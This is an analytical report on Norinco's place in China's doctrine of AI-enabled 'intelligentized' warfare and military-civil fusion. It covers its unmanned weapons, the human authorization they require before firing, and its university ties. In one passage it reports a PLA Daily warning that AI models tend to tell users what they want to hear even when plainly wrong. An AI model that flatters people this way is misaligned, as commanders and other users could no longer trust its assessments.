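# Norinco's role in China's plans for AI-enabled warfare and military-civil fusion

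## What do PLA doctrine and state plans ask of Norinco?

Norinco, formally China North Industries Group Corporation, is a Chinese state-owned company and the country's largest maker of land weapons. Its main customer is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The present group dates from 1999 and also runs civilian businesses, but its main purpose is to arm the Chinese military, according to *Working paper on China North Industries Group Corporation* by IPIS, a Belgian institute that researches the arms trade. Norinco's brochure for applicants to its graduate school, *中国兵器工业集团宣传简介*, lists tanks and other armoured vehicles, long-range artillery and air-defence weapons for the Army, along with "intelligentized" munitions and electro-optical equipment for all the services. At the end of 2024 the group had 223,000 staff and assets of 578 billion yuan.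 The group owns the institutes and factories, while a trading subsidiary, China North Industries Corporation, markets its weapons abroad and is also called Norinco.

The Chinese state wants its arms makers to build weapons for intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's term for war in which AI and autonomous systems shape sensing, decisions and strikes. It also wants them to draw on civilian technology through military-civil fusion (军民融合), its strategy of joining China's civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and capital.

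### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA writers describe intelligentized warfare as the latest stage in a sequence, after mechanized and informatized warfare. The PLA's Academy of Military Science explained in a 2013 textbook that armies won mechanized wars by using materials and energy to destroy the enemy physically. In informatized warfare, the army with better information has the advantage. It links its forces for joint operations and can paralyse the enemy's chain of command with cyberattacks. In 2018, Li Shijiang and two co-authors at the PLA's National Defense University defined intelligentized warfare as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies ...". Iida, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites this definition in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a survey of PLA writing.

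Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized armies would each find and destroy an enemy gun battery differently. In a mechanized army, a scout spots the guns through binoculars and radios their position back, an officer works out the firing data, and a howitzer crew fires enough shells to cover the area. An informatized army sends a drone, which transmits video to headquarters over a shared network. A commander picks the target from a digital map, and a guided shell flies to the coordinates. People still have to find and choose the target, which takes time. In an intelligentized army, software recognizes the guns in the sensor data, ranks them against other targets and proposes which weapon should fire. An uncrewed vehicle may go forward to scout or fire. The commander either approves the proposal or has authorized the machine beforehand.

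PLA theorists are still debating how often the machine should have that permission. In a 2019 article summarized by Iida, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science expected AI to take a central role in tactical command, including choosing targets and giving permission to attack. They wanted automated systems to hold command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where human reactions are too slow. They kept people in direct charge where the political stakes are high or the surroundings complex, so a gun battery on the edge of a town might still need an officer's decision. For a whole campaign, they would hand over only part of the planning. Humans would keep decisions about when to start and end the fighting, and about weapons that cause mass casualties, however good the technology became.

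Chinese military writers also disagree about how sharply intelligentized warfare breaks with earlier warfare. Li Shijiang's group compared AI with gunpowder, which they said made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete. If they are right, Norinco's tanks and guns could become obsolete too. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare", and Wang Li, of a state-owned electronics group, wanted intelligent methods to control the mechanized and informatized weapons that already exist. Under Wang's approach, Norinco would keep building its main products and add sensors, software and uncrewed versions. Official language has settled closer to Wang's view, with a standing formula that calls for the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

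Intelligentization entered official texts gradually. In China's 2015 defence white paper, the PLA was still preparing for "informatized local wars". In 2017 Xi Jinping told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should speed up its intelligentization, and the 2019 white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". The National Defense University then described it as the dominant form of future conflict in the 2020 edition of its textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) treats this as a decisive turn in doctrine. However, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and kept its definitions vague on purpose. The published doctrine therefore gave Norinco's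 engineers no specification to work from.

Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and for further work on the PLA's network information system, in order "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". Although he described this change as gradual, he also pressed the PLA to meet its goals for its centenary in 2027. He demanded better supervision of major projects and a continued fight against corruption, both of which would very likely affect arms makers.

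A month later, two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading PLA journal, discussed how commanders might use such a system. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report on them. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, president of the PLA's Engineering University, wants the PLA to gather battlefield data in bulk, use algorithms to draw up the best plans and let AI automate decisions in real time. Zhu also argued that fairly small investments could bring China relatively large strategic gains, and listed unmanned systems among the technologies it should focus on. Scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology emphasized people and machines making decisions together. These are proposals from military academics, and most would have been familiar to readers of the *PLA Daily* in 2019, since the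 doctrine has gained more in official standing than in content since then.

### Military-civil fusion

China was looking for ways to use civilian technology in its military before the doctrine existed. In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping looked for ways to make economic growth and military modernization support each other, a policy called *junmin jiehe* (军民结合), or "military-civil integration". Hu Jintao introduced the word "fusion" at the 17th Party Congress in 2007. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy and set up a central commission to oversee it. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interprets the attention leaders gave fusion as a sign of weakness, because it came after decades of earlier reform had stalled.

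Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public and favor "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Xi used the second phrase in October 2017, the same month the Party wrote military-civil fusion into its constitution. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the July 2026 session, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), Xi called the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力) a road the military has to take. That account does not mention "military-civil fusion", and Xinhua's English report leaves out the whole passage. Xi still ordered reforms across the boundary between military and civilian bodies and told ministries and local governments to support the armed forces, so the change of name is poor evidence that the policy has lapsed.

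CNAS found no law requiring Chinese companies or researchers to share their technology with the military, though American officials have often described fusion as compulsory. Mike Pence, as vice president, said that companies had to share it "by law and presidential fiat", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law". Fusion appears in the Party's constitution rather than the state's, but that document binds only Party members and merely lists fusion among several strategies. The national legislature had been working on a fusion law for years without passing one. Other statutes, such as the 2015 National Security Law, oblige every citizen and company to help safeguard national security, and are worded so broadly that officials could apply them to almost anything.

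CNAS accepts that the party-state can take a technology it badly wants without relying on a statute. But it doubts that force can do much more, because a complex weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and because companies stall. When regulators asked for user data from Didi, the ride-hailing company first resisted and then handed over paper printouts. Consistent with this view, Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010.

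Stone and Wood's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, written for a US Air Force research institute, gives a more alarming description than CNAS does, of a "state-led, state-directed program" that draws on every lever of state and commercial power. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Stone and Wood describe what Beijing designed, while CNAS describes how little of it had come about. Kania, who had co-written the CNAS paper, nonetheless told a US congressional commission in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States, and might matter most in fields such as robotics and AI.

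The argument about compulsion matters little for Norinco, since the state already owns it. CNAS describes the state-owned arms groups as sclerotic and inclined to protect monopolies that discourage private companies from working with the military. On that reading, Norinco is part of the problem that fusion is meant to fix, and it is expected to work with outsiders who may also become its competitors. By CNAS's count, governments and investors had set up more than 35 fusion funds since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion, but it was an open question whether some of that money flowed back to the state-owned arms industry.

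### What the plans order

Four state plans turn these ambitions into very general tasks. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Its passage on military-civil fusion calls for regular channels between research institutes, universities, companies and "military industry units", and for AI that supports command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also encourages strong civilian research teams to join major defence AI projects. The plan does not name Norinco, which is one of many arms makers covered by the term "military industry units".

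The special plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology followed in August 2017, issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the science commission of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. They wanted the basics of a joint military and civilian innovation system in place by 2020, through shared research facilities, trial schemes and the transfer of results in both directions. Most of this work falls to laboratories and the officials who fund them. A group like Norinco, with its own research institutes and a graduate school, can both take in university research and sell military technology to civilian buyers.

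The most relevant part of the two latest Five-Year Plans is one sentence, which is addressed to the armed forces and names no supplier. The 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, directed the military to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", as Bresnick quotes it. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th plan, which covers the years to 2030, and repeated the sentence almost word for word. When military spokesman Zhang Xiaogang presented the 2026 defence budget that March, he listed the integrated development of the three stages first among the uses of the added spending. According to Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, this was the first budget statement to include "intelligentized".

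The requests for proposals that PLA units publish are more specific than the doctrine and plans, which don't tell a company what to build. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found units asking for AI that helps commanders make decisions, including about targets, for tools that sharpen sensors, and for algorithms that merge data from many sources. These functions are close to the steps in the gun-battery strike. An electronics or software company could offer such products as readily as a tank maker, so the plans point Norinco toward this work but don't reserve it for the company.

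### Doubts about carrying it out

Chinese specialists have written frankly about the obstacles to military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of those, and people in the defence industry another 16. The Northwest Institute of Mechanical & Electrical Engineering, which belongs to Norinco, was the second most common affiliation among the authors, after the National University of Defense Technology. Norinco's own researchers were therefore part of the discussion, although it is unclear from the count which complaints were theirs.

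Their worries cover every step of the strike on the gun battery. Software learns to recognize enemy guns from examples, but China lacks recent combat examples because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises lack the intensity of combat, and writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data is still on paper. Complex and changing terrain confuses sensors on the ground. A drone's video link may lack bandwidth, or an enemy may jam it. Several writers doubted that current AI could tell combatants from civilians, or that officers would trust a recommendation no one could explain. Developers were building systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards, and no test programme could cover every situation an autonomous weapon might meet. An article from a Tsinghua University laboratory described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy"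 compared with that of other military powers.

Bresnick stresses that such articles have limits as evidence. Many of the authors had no access to secret programmes, and those who did could not have written about them. Criticizing the PLA can also damage a career, which suggests that the published complaints are understated. As a remedy, some authors proposed that the PLA work with commercial companies that specialize in processing data, which is a form of military-civil fusion.

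By 2026 Bresnick's emphasis had shifted. In a March article in *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick and two colleagues used thousands of PLA procurement requests to argue that the drive for intelligentization had gone further than most observers assumed, with prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and decision support. Lim (2026) calls their evidence compelling in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Chinese commentators sound more cautious. Zhang Junshe, the military expert Guo interviewed about the 2026 budget, said that mechanization was basically complete and informatization well advanced, but that intelligentization had only just begun. Both judgements can be right, because a military can order many prototypes long before its ordinary units have working systems.

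Chinese military researchers have found at least one way to ease the shortage of training material. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers training their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That may help with language and planning tasks, but it is less clear that it supplies the sensor data from real fighting that targeting systems lack. Fear of American superiority also persists. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of over 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worried that American AI could help to locate and strike China's nuclear missiles.

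The PLA still seems wary of trusting AI, judging by its own newspaper. Lim searched the *PLA Daily* by keyword and found 967 articles touching on AI in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. The number of articles that insisted on the human commander's final authority rose from 45 to 153, somewhat faster than AI coverage as a whole. In June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, the paper warned that AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong, and called this a "severe threat" to a military that increasingly relies on automation.

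The purges are more recent than CSET's 59 articles. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced that it was investigating two of the PLA's most senior generals: Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. Only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 remained. Nouwens had suggested in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* that continuing corruption among senior officers might lead the Party to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyalty. But Lim warns that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that a decision aid that learns from their reports will absorb the exaggeration. Lim cannot show that this has happened. The *PLA Daily* discusses poor data and false reporting at length, but in roughly 57,000 articles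 Lim found none that connected the purges to the quality of military AI.

Lim expects the risk to be greatest in systems that rely on readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. He expects it to be much smaller in targeting and computer vision, where the main input comes from sensors and doesn't depend on commanders reporting honestly. Norinco's vehicles, munitions and optical equipment mostly fall into this lower-risk group, though the older complaints about terrain, jamming and testing still apply to them.

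## Which parts of Norinco build unmanned and AI-enabled weapons, and what has reached the PLA?

Norinco spreads its work on unmanned and AI-enabled weapons over several research institutes and factories. An institute in Beijing designs the vehicles, while others work on sensors, software and guidance. The institute that develops its four-legged robots comes from China South, another state arms group, whose weapons business the government assigned to Norinco in 2025. Norinco shows these weapons at arms fairs and in its own videos, but the PLA rarely announces what it has bought. An official statement confirms PLA service for only one of the main systems described here, a small armed robot.

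### The institutes and factories

The China North Vehicle Research Institute in Beijing designs Norinco's tanks and other armoured vehicles. In June 2014, Norinco opened China's first research centre there for unmanned ground vehicles, which are driven remotely or by their own software. A Norinco deputy general manager said the centre would serve the military, the police, civilian users and foreign buyers (Zhao, 2014, *An open road lies ahead for unmanned, robot vehicles*). The institute had already helped develop China's lunar rovers, but its deputy director, Meng Hong, thought China would need at least five years to catch up with the United States, Germany and Israel in the most advanced parts of the field, such as sensing the surroundings and making decisions.

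Chinese engineers had built some unmanned military vehicles by then, but the PLA did not use them widely, as Meng acknowledged two weeks later in Zhao's *PLA working to develop unmanned armored vehicles* (2014). Major General Xu Hang, president of the PLA's armoured forces academy, said in the same article that the military had only begun to explore how to convert its existing armoured vehicles.

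Unmanned systems are now one of the vehicle institute's four main fields, according to Norinco's graduate-school brochure. Several other institutes in the brochure work on sensing and decision-making technology that unmanned vehicles need. The North Automatic Control Technology Institute in Taiyuan develops fire-control and command systems and has a laboratory for unmanned swarms. The Xi'an Institute of Applied Optics works on recognizing targets automatically. The Southwest Institute of Technical Physics in Chengdu has a laboratory for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and can help a vehicle map the ground ahead. The brochure doesn't connect these laboratories to particular weapons.

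The "robotic wolves" come from an automation research institute in Mianyang, Sichuan. In April 2026 *China Daily* placed the institute under Norinco, in an article that Asia News Network republished as *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026). Older sources place it under China South, which was correct at the time. The graduate-school brochure, with figures from the end of 2024, still places it under China South, though it lists the institute among the 14 that train Norinco's students. The institute then had more than 1,100 staff and worked on legged robots, drones and fire control. The wolves project began in 2020 and was first shown publicly in late 2022, so the early work predates the government's decision to combine the two groups.

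That decision became public in June 2025 through Changan Automobile, a carmaker that China South controlled. With the State Council's approval, China South's car business would become a separate state-owned company, and the state would transfer its stake in the rest of China South to Norinco, according to SMM's *Changan Automobile Announces Restructuring Progress* (2025). It is unclear from company filings whether the transfer is complete. Jianshe Industry (建设工业), a listed maker of small arms and car parts, still described itself as controlled by China South in its annual report of April 2026, *2025 年年度报告* (2026). That could be true even if the merger is complete, because China South could have kept its Jianshe shares when it became a Norinco subsidiary.

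Whatever its legal status, the merger gives Norinco other work on unmanned equipment and intelligent weapons besides the wolves. Jianshe reported that it had completed its 2025 development tasks for small unmanned equipment. It aimed to have customers try the equipment and to sell it in small batches. China South had also founded an institute for intelligent weapons in Hangzhou, registered in January 2022 with capital of 2.6 billion yuan. The institute leads China South's work on intelligent equipment and has a national key laboratory, according to its exhibitor page at the World Robot Conference, *Hangzhou Zhiyuan Research Institute Co., Ltd*.

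The larger unmanned vehicles are harder to match to factories. Norinco's best-known vehicle plant, Inner Mongolia First Machinery in Baotou, builds the group's main battle tanks, but public accounts of the unmanned vehicles usually credit Norinco as a whole.

### Remote control, driving and choosing targets

Arms makers use "autonomous" for machines with very different abilities. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle and fires its weapons from a distance. A vehicle that drives autonomously finds its own way to a place a person has chosen, though a person may still control the gun. A weapon that chooses targets autonomously decides what to attack and attacks it without a further human decision. This last ability roughly matches the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon. A robot whose software finds a target but waits for a person's permission to fire does not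 meet that definition.

Kania (2020) warned in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that outsiders can't easily tell these abilities apart by looking at a weapon. Official Chinese definitions don't help much. The PLA's 2011 dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. But in 2018, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations proposed a ban covering only weapons that no one could switch off, struck indiscriminately and kept learning by themselves. Hardly any military wants such a weapon, so China could support the ban and still develop most kinds of autonomous weapon.

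| System | What people and software do | Firmest evidence of status |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp Claw I | Human-controlled; Norinco also claims autonomous operation | In PLA service, numbers unknown |
| Lynx family | People drive and fire by remote control | Shown on video with operators in PLA uniform |
| VU-T10 | People operate it from a control vehicle | Test-fired by Norinco |
| VU-T2 | Can do some of its own driving | Displayed abroad for export |
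| Robotic wolves | Plan their own routes; a person permits firing | Offered for export; PLA drills with robots of this kind |
| Loitering-munition carrier, maker unnamed | Munitions said to find and attack targets themselves | Previewed as an export product |

The Sharp Claw I is the Norinco robot confirmed to be in PLA service. In April 2020 the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command confirmed a state television report that the army was using it, according to Janes' *Norinco's Sharp Claw I UGV in service with Chinese army*. The tracked robot is 60 centimetres high, weighs 120 kilograms, has a range of one kilometre and can carry a light machine gun. Norinco first displayed it in 2014 at the airshow in Zhuhai, China's main arms fair. The command did not say how many robots the army had, which units had them or when they entered service. That July, Chinese state media showed a small armed tracked robot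 that may have been the same model. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020), humans would control that robot, but it was unclear whether it had any autonomy beyond remote control.

The Lynx vehicles are larger, and people clearly control them. In October 2021 Norinco released a video of unmanned versions of this six-wheeled all-terrain vehicle, which it unveiled jointly with China South. One version carried a 40 mm gun and guided missiles, and others carried a mortar, a rocket launcher or air-defence missiles. The operators wore PLA uniforms and used handheld controllers, according to Cranny-Evans in *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles*. They seemed to work in pairs, with one person driving and the other firing. If so, the vehicle keeps soldiers out of the line of fire but frees few of them for other work. The mortar had no visible loading mechanism,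 so someone would probably have to stand beside it to load it. The uniforms suggest that the army took part in the trials, but they don't show that it bought the vehicles.

Norinco's larger VU-T10 is closer to a light armoured vehicle. It weighs about 12 tonnes and carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and an anti-tank missile launcher. Its operators control it from a separate command vehicle. Norinco displayed it at Zhuhai in 2024 and later posted footage, apparently in July 2025, of it firing its cannon. Mandal noted in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials* that the company did not give the results. The footage shows that the cannon works on the vehicle, but not how well the vehicle hits a target or copes with jamming.

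Norinco claims more for the VU-T2, a two-tonne tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun and a missile launcher. It combines lidar, cameras and radar with digital maps to do some or all of its own driving, and it can detect and identify targets ahead. Two people still operate it, from at most about three kilometres away, according to Army Recognition's *China Advances Sharp Claw VU-T2 Tracked UGV Toward Future Ground Combat*. That short range suggests why self-driving matters, since a vehicle that loses its radio link behind a hill needs some ability to carry on or return by itself. Norinco displayed the VU-T2 for foreign buyers at UMEX 2026, an exhibition of unmanned systems. The stated figures come from that sales display, and Army Recognition did not report a test of them.

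### The robotic wolves and the loitering munitions

The wolves can navigate on their own but need a human's permission to fire. Zeng Kan, who manages the project at the Mianyang institute, offers buyers three models, for attack, reconnaissance and carrying supplies. Each can carry 25 kilograms, climb stairs and run for at least two hours on a battery. Once given orders, a wolf maps its surroundings, plans a route and avoids obstacles, and several wolves can share what they find. After locking on to a target, they send the information to their human controllers and wait for permission, according to Asia News Network. This requirement could depend on little more than a software setting, which a foreign buyer might want to change, and the article doesn't describe any technical barrier to doing so.

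The PLA displayed its newest four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 and has since used them in street-fighting drills. TVB News' *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026) reports that in March 2026 state television showed what it described as mass-produced wolves in simulated urban combat, with more than 100 robots carrying 25-kilogram loads. Norinco's institute probably made them, since the name and load match, but neither report names the maker. Another source is possible, because *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) reports that rifle-carrying versions of a commercial robot dog from Unitree, a private company, have also appeared in PLA exercises.

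Singleton and colleagues, writing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, say the robots are "not propaganda props" and think such machines could help the PLA absorb losses in an invasion of Taiwan. The drills support the first claim, since an army that wanted only publicity images would have little reason to rehearse alley fighting with so many robots, but they are weaker evidence for the second. A robot that runs for two hours and carries 25 kilograms could scout a stairwell or bring up ammunition, but it would need a steady supply of charged batteries and enough people to authorize its shots.

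An unmanned tracked vehicle previewed for the Zhuhai airshow of December 2026 seems to go beyond the wolves. It carries dozens of loitering munitions, small flying weapons that circle over an area until they find a target, and can launch many of them in a short time, like a rocket launcher. The munitions can then search for and attack targets on their own within a radius of more than ten kilometres, according to China News Service's *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团”* (2026).

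The autonomy is in the munitions, and the vehicle that carries them may be under simple remote control. The phrase "on their own" is also unclear. A person might keep some control by choosing the area and type of target beforehand, or by being able to call off an attack. China News Service called the vehicle an export type and did not name its maker. Norinco is an obvious candidate, but other state groups make similar weapons. Science and Technology Daily reported that the missile maker CASIC had announced a new loitering-munition system for the same show. The vehicle therefore can't count as evidence of what Norinco has built, let alone of what the PLA has.

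### A brigade as one system

At Zhuhai in November 2024, Norinco presented an entire AI-enabled brigade. It combined new armoured vehicles with drone swarms, loitering munitions and electronic-warfare equipment, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*. The English name on display was "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade". "Synthetic" probably translates 合成, the Chinese military term for combined arms, meaning tanks, infantry and artillery in one unit. The drones are meant to find the enemy, the jammers to interfere with its radios, and the vehicles to fire at targets they have not seen themselves.

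This requires a system that connects the sensors to the weapons. Norinco showed one at the same fair, the Intelligent Precision Strike System, which had been part of a recent PLA exercise. It sent out drones, built a model of the battlefield from their live data and tracked targets. It then drew up strike plans, passed firing data to the weapons and carried out follow-up strikes. In the video at Norinco's stand, almost every step was autonomous except the command to fire.

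This sequence closely follows the intelligentized strike on the gun battery in PLA doctrine, in the version where a commander approves the software's proposal. Singleton and colleagues quote a PLA publication's phrase for the same division of labour, "human-set intent, machine-executed operations", although the article they cite is about foreign militaries. Unlike a gunner aiming at one vehicle, who knows what he is shooting at, an officer who approves a plan for twenty targets under time pressure has to rely on the software for nearly everything he knows about them. A person still gives the order, so strictly speaking the system doesn't choose its targets autonomously, but in practice the difference could be small.

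The exercise is better evidence than a display because it shows the PLA at least trying the system. But the account of how much the system automated comes from a company video, and Defense One did not report how often it found the right targets. Chinese military analysts have claimed that such brigades are ahead of their American counterparts in digitization. An exhibition display is weak evidence for that claim, and the exercise shows one product in use, not a PLA brigade equipped with the whole set.

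Norinco took the same approach at the next show, which opened on 7 December 2026. According to *超3000件防务装备、468项兵器重器“集结”！直击2026年珠海航展* (黄 and 于, 2026), it grouped 468 items into eight zones by their roles in a modern land battle, and one zone was for unmanned combat. More than 30 percent of the items were new or improved. In *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026), the PLA's news site, China Military, also emphasized the debut of several unmanned combat systems.

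Norinco displayed the VT4B, the newest version of its export tank, in the middle of the hall. A Norinco spokesman said in 央视新闻's *视频丨珠海航展12月7日起举办 超三成展品上新 有这些亮点* (2026) that the tank carries its own drone and can fight in a network with other aircraft and unmanned ground vehicles. He called this "platform plus intelligence" (平台加智能). Wang Li recommended much the same approach for existing weapons in the doctrinal debate. The same news report showed a ten-tonne unmanned boat, the Sharp Shark 10, which visitors could steer in a simulator with a joystick, so remote control was evidently still considered worth promoting.

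Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026), a commentary carried on the PLA's site, described the show's focus as shifting from how single weapons perform to how they work together. Exhibitors have other reasons to present their products this way. Defense News' *The PLA super-sizes its weapons displays it at China’s biennial air show* (2026) describes the show's aims as impressing Chinese and foreign audiences and winning exports. A customer who wants a whole system has to buy more than one vehicle.

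### Zeng Yi's forecast

In 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior Norinco executive, told the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting". According to TechNode, he predicted that autonomous weapons would be everywhere on the world's battlefields by 2025. "We are sure about the direction," he added.

Zeng was right about the direction, at least for his own company. In 2014 Norinco's engineers had a few vehicles that the army hardly used. By 2026 they had an armed robot in service, a strike system tried out in an exercise, and probably the wolves in PLA drills. But Zeng was wrong about the date if "autonomous" means that a weapon chooses its own targets. At the end of 2025, Norinco's best-documented systems still had a person at the controls or needed human permission to fire. The munitions said to attack on their own appeared a year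 later, as an export product of uncertain origin.

Zeng's forecast was about the whole world, so Norinco's products alone can't show whether it was right. The PLA may also have weapons it has not shown, and Kania thought in 2020 that its capabilities very likely went well beyond what public sources reveal. But secret weapons would not make the forecast correct, because weapons that were everywhere on the battlefield would be hard to hide. Soldiers also still fight and die in large numbers in Ukraine, despite the heavy use of drones there.

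## How does Norinco work with universities and take part in PLA vehicle competitions?

Norinco's research institutes draw engineers and ideas from Chinese universities, especially Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. These ties are old and openly military, but public sources rarely link a named Norinco institute to a specific AI project at either university. Norinco has also entered "Crossing Obstacles" (跨越险阻), the PLA Army's contest for unmanned ground vehicles, and one of its four-legged robots reached the final in 2016. The army seems to have used the contest mainly to find out what technology existed, and it led to no known order for a Norinco vehicle.

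### How university research reaches an arms maker

Chinese officials divide defence research between universities, research institutes and the big arms groups. Universities explore new technology. Institutes run by the PLA or the arms groups solve specific technical problems and develop key components, and the groups manage large projects and turn the results into equipment. This description, cited in *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), comes from the agency that protects classified information at universities. Norinco owns both institutes and factories, so it mainly needs early research and trained people from universities.

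Beijing Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Science and Technology are Norinco's most obvious partners for historical reasons. Both belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities under the ministry that oversees the defence industry. They also belong to an older group, the "Seven Sons of the Arms Industry" (兵工七子), which answered to the Ministry of Ordnance Industry until the government dissolved the ministry in 1986. Norinco's Chinese name still includes the words "ordnance industry" (兵器工业) from the ministry's name. According to Joske, all the universities in the older group still research and develop weapons. This makes cooperation with Norinco likely but is not evidence of joint work on AI.

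Laboratories are the most visible channel for cooperation with universities. Joske found more than 160 defence laboratories in civilian universities. The PLA and the state's defence-industry agency jointly supervise the most prestigious kind, whose English names often omit the word "defence". Such a laboratory is good evidence that a university does long-term military research in a field, but weaker evidence about any one arms maker, since several may use the results. A joint laboratory with a named Norinco institute would link the university to Norinco specifically, though the agreement alone would not show that anything developed there had gone into a weapon.

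Funded projects would be stronger evidence, because a contract shows who commissioned the work and what they asked for, but the state classifies much of this research. Universities need security credentials to take part in classified work. The credentials have three tiers, which roughly correspond to confidential, secret and top secret. More than 150 universities had them by November 2017, and Joske identified eight in the top tier. Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the eight, announced in 2006 that it had passed the examination. A credential shows that the state trusts a university with secret weapons work, but not which projects it does or for whom. One Chinese study cited by Joske estimated that more than half the academics at the Seven Sons had worked on defence projects.

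Graduates may matter more than any of these projects, because they bring unpublished know-how. In the late 2010s more than 10,000 graduates of the Seven Sons joined the defence research sector each year, just under 30 percent of those who found jobs. At some of the seven, about half of the new PhDs joined it. Since 2007 the state has also offered a scholarship to 2,000 students a year, each sponsored by an arms group or the nuclear weapons programme. They study in designated fields and then must work for their sponsor for five years. Joske's figures also cover makers of aircraft, missiles and ships, so they don't show how many graduates went to Norinco or how many of those worked on AI.

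Co-written papers are the easiest evidence to check because journals print each author's employer. A paper with one author at a university and another at a Norinco institute shows that they worked on the same problem, and usually what it was. It doesn't show that the method works outside the authors' tests or that Norinco used it in a vehicle. Published papers probably underrepresent the most sensitive work.

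### Norinco's ties on public record

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, runs the main public database on these links. Joske wrote the report that accompanied its launch in 2019, which the US State Department helped to fund. In September 2025 ASPI added partnerships between universities and the state-owned arms groups to the database (*The 2025 expansion*, 2025). ASPI concluded that dozens of China's top universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned arms makers.

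That conclusion covers 12 arms groups, and it is hard to tell how much applies to Norinco. ASPI reserves most of the database's 186 profiles for subscribers. It also has not catalogued the groups' subsidiaries, which it thinks number in the hundreds if not thousands. This gap is large for Norinco, because subsidiary institutes design its vehicles and software.

ASPI publishes notes on what it adds each month. Between June and November 2026, it recorded a research centre shared by Tianjin University and a company under the missile maker CASIC, and an agreement between a Nanjing aeronautics university and an institute of the state aero-engine group. Its new entry for Norinco concerned tank production with Pakistan. New entries for Beijing Institute of Technology included work on intelligent electric vehicles with a university in Uzbekistan, and one for Nanjing University of Science and Technology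 covered a nanotechnology laboratory with a Kazakh university. None of the notes mentions an AI agreement between Norinco and either Beijing Institute of Technology or Nanjing University of Science and Technology. ASPI evidently records agreements between companies and universities when it finds them, but the notes cover only new entries, so an older agreement could still be in the profiles.

ASPI's database also rates each university's risk as low, medium, high or very high, based on factors such as the number of defence laboratories and the level of partnership with arms makers. The ratings estimate how likely a foreign partner's research is to end up helping the Chinese military. A high rating is a reason to look closely at a university, but it doesn't prove that a particular project supplied a particular weapon.

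Beijing Institute of Technology's own research database provides more direct evidence, with four profiles that list the Norinco group or its companies as outside partners. One lists the group itself, and another lists it under its abbreviation, CNGC, alongside Nanjing University of Science and Technology. A third lists Norinco's trading company and the Northern Information Control Research Academy Group, a Norinco subsidiary. The fourth includes Beijing North Vehicle Group, one of Norinco's vehicle makers. Such databases usually compile these lists from co-written papers, so university and Norinco staff have probably published together several times.

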